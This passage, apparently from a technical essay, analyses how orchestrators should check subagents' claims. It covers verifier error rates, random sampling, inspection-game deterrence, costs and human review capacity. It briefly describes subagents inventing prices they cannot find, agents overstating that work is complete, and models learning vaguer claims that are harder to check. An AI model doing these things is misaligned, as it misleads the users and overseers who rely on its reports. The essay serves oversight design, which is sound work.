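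More controlled tests suggest that such instructions can help, but can also lead models to reject correct work. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models judged answers that came with persuasive explanations. Telling them to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. The effect varied between models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that models given prompts designed to find errors wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

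When only 1.5% of claims are false, only about 4% of the rejections from a verifier that strict would be correct. The orchestrator should therefore ask for the evidence behind a rejection, such as the price-list line that contradicts the claim, and check it before changing anything.

Naming the kind of error to look for may work better than asking a checker to be more suspicious. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for missing steps in chains of reasoning. They found 31% of the omissions when given a general prompt and 79% when the prompt listed types of error, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. When the prompt told them to look only for omissions, they found 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound chains.

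A claim is not proven just because a verifier tried to refute it and failed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that the verifier will miss a faulty assumption it shares with the claim's author.

### Why some checks should stay random

An orchestrator that checks only suspicious or important claims learns nothing about the rest. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 might also be acceptable, so the reviewers could have found all of the good papers or as few as 13% of them. Chang and Zhang prove that, without further assumptions, agreement between reviewers can't determine the share they found, no matter how many reviewers there are. Checking a random sample of 192 of the 800 would give an estimate of the number of good papers missed,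 accurate to within 50 with 95% confidence.

Even if a selection rule picks 200 of 1,000 claims for checking and 120 turn out to be false, it may have missed most of the errors. The 60% error rate among the checked claims is also not an estimate of the agent's overall error rate, because the rule chose claims that seemed likely to be wrong.

A developer can get both benefits by splitting the checks between priority claims and a random sample of the rest. Suppose an orchestrator checks ten of the 40 claims in each report: the five with the highest expected benefit and five chosen at random from the other 35. After 100 reports, it has checked 500 of the 3,500 lower-priority claims. If 10 of those 500 were false, about 70 of the 3,500 probably are. The developer can add the errors found in the priority claims and divide by all 4,000 claims to estimate the agent's error rate. If the estimate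 for the lower-priority claims is high, the selection rule is missing too many false claims.

Choi and colleagues used a similar method. They grouped a model's answers by stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group and weighted the results by group size. This works even if the stated probabilities are badly wrong, because they only determine the groups. With 200 checks, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when each group received checks in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points when every group received the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping can make the estimate less accurate if the checks are divided poorly.

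### When checks deter false claims

Checks can also affect how often agents make unsupported claims. Game theorists study this in inspection games, where an inspector who can't check everything tries to deter someone from breaking a rule.

Suppose that a subagent can't find a price. It can admit this, which earns nothing, or it can invent one. An invented price earns *g* if it passes and costs *d* if a check exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *c*, the expected result of inventing the price is

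(1 − *c*) × *g* − *c* × *d*

This is negative, so that admitting ignorance pays better, when

*c* > *g* / (*g* + *d*)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, the chance of exposure has to exceed 10%. Checking 8 of 40 claims at random with a verifier that catches 80% of errors gives a 16% chance, which is enough. If the penalty is four times the gain, the chance has to exceed 20%, so the same checks are too few.

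Predictable checks fail this test for every claim they don't cover. If checks cover only prices, an invented release date has no chance of being caught, so no penalty can deter it. Random checks give every claim some chance of being caught if it is false.

Larger penalties allow fewer checks, but the subagent also loses more when a true claim is wrongly rejected. Suppose the subagent also gains *g* when a true claim passes and loses *d* when the verifier wrongly rejects it. It benefits from stating a true claim only if the chance of a wrong rejection is below the same threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a verifier that wrongly rejects 37.3% of the true claims it checks is tolerable if it checks a fifth of them, because the chance that a true claim is wrongly rejected is then 7.5%. If the verifier checked all of them, the subagent would do better to leave out true claims as well as false ones.

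The condition applies mainly to training, where developers repeatedly reward some behaviours and penalise others. If inventing prices lowers a model's reward on balance, the model should gradually do it less. In a single run, exposing a false claim doesn't change the model, and the subagent usually faces no penalty. A warning in the brief that someone will check the report might make the subagent more careful, but that is an instruction, not a penalty. During a run, a check protects the user mainly by catching the error before anyone acts on it.

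Even in training, the formula gives the direction of the incentive but not the size of its effect. Many false claims are unintentional, such as those that come from misreading a table, and a penalty reduces these only if the model can learn to read more carefully. A model might also learn to write vaguer claims, which are harder to check. "Prices start at around $400" is less likely to fail a check than "the package costs $400", so a developer who counts only failed checks could mistake vaguer reports for more accurate ones.

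## What do checks cost, and when do they repay it?

Every check uses tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) and may delay the next step. It can also fill the orchestrator's context, take up a person's attention, or lead the orchestrator to reject true claims. Token use is the easiest of these drawbacks to measure, but it is often one of the smallest.

### Tokens and waiting time

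Delegation uses many tokens even before anyone checks the results. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. People probably give multi-agent systems harder questions, so these figures don't show that delegating a given task nearly quadruples its token use.

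How many tokens checking adds depends largely on how many steps the verifier examines. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on simulated customer service tasks, with a verifier examining every action. This used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an agent working alone, although a separate planning stage caused part of the increase. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), the verifier ran five times on each worker's output and used 31% to 62% of all tokens, depending on the agent model.

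*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) kept the overhead much lower by checking only actions that change something. In its simulated airline tasks, an agent could look up flights freely, but a verifier running on the same model had to approve any booking or cancellation.

| Agent and verifier | Extra cost per task | Median wait per passed check | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 cents | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
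| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 cents | 11.3 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7 cents | 19.2 seconds | 44.8 seconds |

The verifier raised the bill by 7% to 21%. The delays were more noticeable, since the average GPT-5.4 task took 40% longer. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, the median wait fell to 2.6 seconds, and the average task took only 0.4 seconds longer than without checks.

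A program that follows fixed rules can be cheaper still. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect false citations, found that rule-based tools check an entry for a fraction of a cent, while a single call to a language model costs cents. Verifiers that work as agents cost two to five times as much as a single call, without a matching gain in accuracy. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) also found that paying more for a verifier didn't always improve accuracy. In the worst cases, one verifier multiplied the time for a step by 28.9 and its cost by 53.2, though the step itself ran on a small, cheap model.

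Slow checks can use up much of the time saved by running subagents in parallel. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a programming session in which three subagents took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes. Running them together took about 12 minutes instead of 25. If an orchestrator then checked 40 claims one after another, at 11.3 seconds each, the checks would take seven and a half of the 13 minutes saved.

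### Space in the orchestrator's context

During the same session, the orchestrator suggested checking on its subagents. Garg agreed, and the tool returned a subagent's whole raw transcript, which added tens of thousands of tokens to the main conversation. A second status check did the same. The orchestrator later ranked these checks as a bigger use of tokens than all the work its four subagents had duplicated. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, so he treats the ranking as the orchestrator's own account and vouches only for the timings and transcripts.

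Garg argues that tokens are a one-time cost, whereas material in the context affects every later turn. But tokens that stay in the context usually add to the bill on later turns too, because the model processes its context again each turn and providers usually charge for that, often at a reduced rate. If a check adds 30,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context and the orchestrator takes 40 more turns, it processes 1.2 million extra tokens. Garg also believes that irrelevant material makes it harder for the model to pick out what matters, but he hasn't measured this.

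A check should therefore add as little text as possible. A search can return only the relevant line of a price list, and a test program can print only its failures and a total. Sending a subagent to do the check also saves space, but the result is another unchecked report.

### True claims that a verifier rejects

The airline verifier made agents more reliable overall, raising the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. But in one task, the Gemini verifier blocked a change after the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". The agent had completed this task in all four attempts without the verifier, but succeeded only once with it.

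A wrong rejection does little harm if the agent can answer the objection and continue. The small models that Sah and colleagues tested rarely could. They completed the task at most 21% of the time after a block, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. Difficult tasks probably trigger more blocks, so the blocks didn't cause all of these failures.

### Blocking checks and background checks

An orchestrator can wait for a check to finish before it uses a claim, or carry on while the check runs. Anthropic faced a similar choice with subagents. Its lead agent waited for each group to finish, which kept coordination simple but let one slow subagent hold up the whole system. Letting the lead agent continue would save time but make it harder to keep results consistent and stop errors from spreading.

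Ro and colleagues built a system that runs checks in the background. When a step finishes, its verifier starts, and so do the next steps. If the verifier leaves the output unchanged, the system keeps the later work. If the verifier corrects the output, the system discards the steps that relied on it and runs them again. When *m* is the chance that the verifier leaves the output unchanged, the expected waste is

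(1 − *m*) × the cost of the steps started early, including their own checks

Suppose a check takes 30 seconds, during which the agent can complete three more steps at 10 cents each. If *m*, the chance that the check leaves the output unchanged, is 0.8, continuing without waiting wastes 6 cents on average and saves up to 30 seconds. In the tests, verifiers often left 60% to 80% of outputs unchanged, but some left only 10% to 13% unchanged on tool-use tasks, where most of the work done before the check finished would be wasted. Compared with waiting for each check, running checks in the background cut the average time to a fully verified answer by 48.7% on a coding benchmark, 30.6% on a mathematics benchmark and 21.9% on an instruction-following benchmark.

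To avoid unnecessary reruns, the system keeps later work if the corrected output closely resembles the original. This doesn't work for code or mathematics, where a single changed digit can make an answer wrong and similarity of wording was no better than chance at showing whether two answers were equivalent. For these tasks, the system discards all later work after any correction.

If a claim fails a check late, the orchestrator may have to correct its notes, warn subagents that received the claim in their briefs, and restore files. Restoring files is risky when agents share a folder. In Garg's session, one subagent ran a command that temporarily set aside all unsaved changes in a code repository while other subagents were writing to it. Nothing broke, but using such a command for a rollback could remove other agents' correct work along with the faulty work.

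The orchestrator also has to know which conclusions relied on the claim. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) tested a system that records these links in advance, so that finding everything a withdrawn statement affects takes less than a microsecond. When a language model built the records, it used about 97,000 tokens for a text of 6,000 tokens. By the paper's estimate, this uses fewer tokens than rereading the whole text for each question after about 16 questions. The records are therefore worth building for claims that many later steps will use, but not for a claim used only once.

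Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A sensible compromise is to draft the email while the check runs and wait for the result before sending it.

### Can output outgrow people's capacity to check it?

Developers can buy more tokens more easily than they can expand people's attention. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) compare *G*, the rate at which agents produce decisions for approval, with *H*, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While *G* is no higher than *H*, the reviewer can examine the evidence for each decision. As *G* rises further, the reviewer eventually has too little time per decision to understand what the agent did. They still have to approve each one, so they start to rely on signals such as passing tests. Nobody then has both the authority to make the decision and the capacity to understand it, which Romanchuk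 and Bondar call a responsibility vacuum.

The argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or damaging if wrong, such as deployments and payments. Romanchuk and Bondar don't test it empirically or estimate how far *G* must exceed *H* before review breaks down.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change code) per engineer. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

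| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The decline in human review fits the argument, but Romanchuk and Bondar predict an abrupt breakdown, whereas reviews with comments fell by about half. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have understood it.

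One reply to the argument is to automate more checks. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of checking that gets done when people can't keep up:

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*)

Here *m* is the share of checking that software can do (not the match rate above), *V* is the human capacity available, *κ* is the human capacity each item needs, and *G* is the number of items. If software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% gets done. If output then doubles, the total falls to 40%. Automating 60% of the checking would raise the total to 70%, but people would still cover only a quarter of the part that needs human judgement.

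Romanchuk and Bondar go further, arguing that automated checks make human review worse because reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. The available evidence can't settle this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because a heavy workload had led them to adopt it.

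Smaller reports are a more direct remedy, since they reduce *κ*. If a person receives ten reports of 40 claims each and needs 30 seconds to check a claim, checking everything takes 200 minutes. Checking only the ten claims in each report that affect a decision takes 50. Splitting the same 400 claims into more reports would save no time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends making each claim easy to challenge. UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents* describe one way to do this, a "receipt" that lists the claim, its evidence, the commands the subagent ran and any open questions. If a report gives no evidence, the recipient can reject it without checking further.

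People can also stop approving decisions that don't need their approval. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a tool from Cursor, a maker of programming software, that approves pull requests up to a level of risk the user sets. This is better than asking a person to approve everything, because people tend to approve carelessly when they are asked often. Garg dropped a plan to confirm each subagent launch partly because he expected to start approving them without thinking.

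Romanchuk and Bondar accept that such measures can postpone the problem but maintain that it will return as output grows. That holds only if the organisation lets output grow without limit. It can instead run fewer agents, which is one of the three solutions they propose. The others are to make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions, or to let automated systems decide and hold the organisation liable. The harder problem is that companies have an incentive to do none of these. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), automation keeps getting cheaper while expert checking gets more expensive, which encourages companies to use work that nobody has verified.

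### A simple decision model

UT Austin's slides recommend a second agent when the expected benefit of its review exceeds the cost. The following model adds labels to that comparison. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

- *p* is the chance that the claim is false.
- *L* is the loss if someone uses the false claim.
- *s* is the share of false claims that a check catches.
- *a* is the share of false claims that a label stops the reader from using.
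- *c* is the cost of a check, and *k* is the cost of a label. Both include the cost of rejecting true claims.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept the claim | *pL* |
| Label it | *k* + *p*(1 − *a*)*L* |
| Check it | *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* |

A label is cheaper than a check when

*pL*(*s* − *a*) < *c* − *k*

Suppose 5% of claims are false. A check costs $2 per claim and catches 90% of the false ones, while a label costs $0.10 and stops 40% of them. The check therefore costs $1.90 more than the label. If a false claim would cost $20, the check prevents an average of $0.50 more in losses per claim than the label does, so a label is enough. If a false claim would cost $200, the check prevents $5 more, so it is the better choice.

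| Loss from a false claim | Accept | Label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | **$0.10** | $0.16 | $2.01 |
| $20 | $1.00 | **$0.70** | $2.10 |
| $200 | $10.00 | $6.10 | **$3.00** |

Accepting a claim is cheaper than labelling it when *paL* is less than *k*, and cheaper than checking it when *psL* is less than *c*. With these numbers, accepting is cheapest when *L* is below $5, labelling is cheapest from $5 to $76, and checking is cheapest above $76. If only 1.5% of claims were false, as in the finance audits, those limits would rise to about $17 and $253.

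A label is the best choice at some level of loss only if *k*/*a* is less than *c*/*s*, meaning it stops errors with less effort than a check does. In this example, the label has to stop at least 4.5% of false claims. If readers ignore the label, the only sensible choices are to accept the claim or check it.

Wrongly rejected claims can make up most of the cost of a check. Suppose running it costs $0.10, the verifier rejects 5% of true claims, and each wrong rejection costs $40 in lost or repeated work. Since 95% of claims are true, the total is

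$0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05 × $40 = $2.00

Labels can be expensive for the same reason. If a label made readers ignore half of all true claims, and each true claim was worth $10 to them, the label would cost $4.75, more than the check. A label can also leave the checking to the user, who may have to open the price list themselves.

### Four tasks

The next table uses the same values for *s*, *a* and *k*. The claim about the code migration is more likely to be false because agents are less reliable when they claim that work is complete. The check on the payment costs more because a person has to phone the supplier.

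| Task | Claim | *p* | *L* | *c* | Accept | Label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background summary | "The vendor was founded in 2011" | 5% | $2 | $2 | **$0.10** | $0.16 | $2.01 |
| Code migration | "I updated every call to the old function" | 20% | $100 | $1 | $20.00 | $12.10 | **$3.00** |
| File deletion | "No program uses this file" | 5% | $1,000 | $2 | $50.00 | $30.10 | **$7.00** |
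| Payment | "This is the supplier's account number" | 1% | $5,000 | $10 | $50.00 | $30.10 | **$15.00** |

Reuse and reversibility can change these answers by changing the loss.

| Change | New *L* | Accept | Label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 later reports repeat the founding date | $200 | $10.00 | $6.10 | **$3.00** |
| The migrated code stays on a test copy until release | $3 | $0.60 | **$0.46** | $1.06 |
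| The file goes to a trash folder first | $10 | $0.50 | **$0.40** | $2.05 |
| The bank can recall the payment | $200 | $2.00 | **$1.30** | $10.20 |

The founding date is not worth checking for one summary, but a single check can protect every later report that uses the date. At $2 per use, the check becomes the cheapest choice after 38 uses. The orchestrator would have to periodically recheck facts that change, such as prices, so reuse would help less.

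Making an action reversible can be cheaper than checking the claim behind it, but only if someone notices the error in time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody misses the file before the trash folder is emptied. The expected loss is then

0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $109

which is above the $76 limit, so the orchestrator should check after all. The same applies to a test copy of migrated code if its tests don't cover the missing call, and to a payment if nobody reads the bank statement until the recall period has passed.

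The system that carries out an action can provide another check with little extra work. In one of the airline tasks, a verifier accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. The booking system had the card's balance on record and rejected the payment. A payment system could also reject any account number that isn't on the supplier's record.

### When the inputs are unknown

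Developers will rarely know all six inputs. They can measure *c*, except for the cost of wrong rejections, from bills and logs. They can estimate *p* and *s* by having people check a sample of claims. *a* is the least certain, because the tests of labels on AI models covered permissions, not findings. *L* is often a guess, and an average may not show a loss too large for the user to bear.

A rough estimate of the error rate is enough when a more exact one wouldn't change the decision. For the irreversible file deletion, a check is cheaper than a label unless fewer than about 0.4% of such claims are false, so the choice is the same whether the true rate is 2% or 10%. The payment has nearly the same limit, but its assumed error rate is only 1%. If the real rate were 0.3%, a label would be slightly cheaper than the phone call in this model. The developer would then need a measured error rate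 for account numbers, or a cheaper check.
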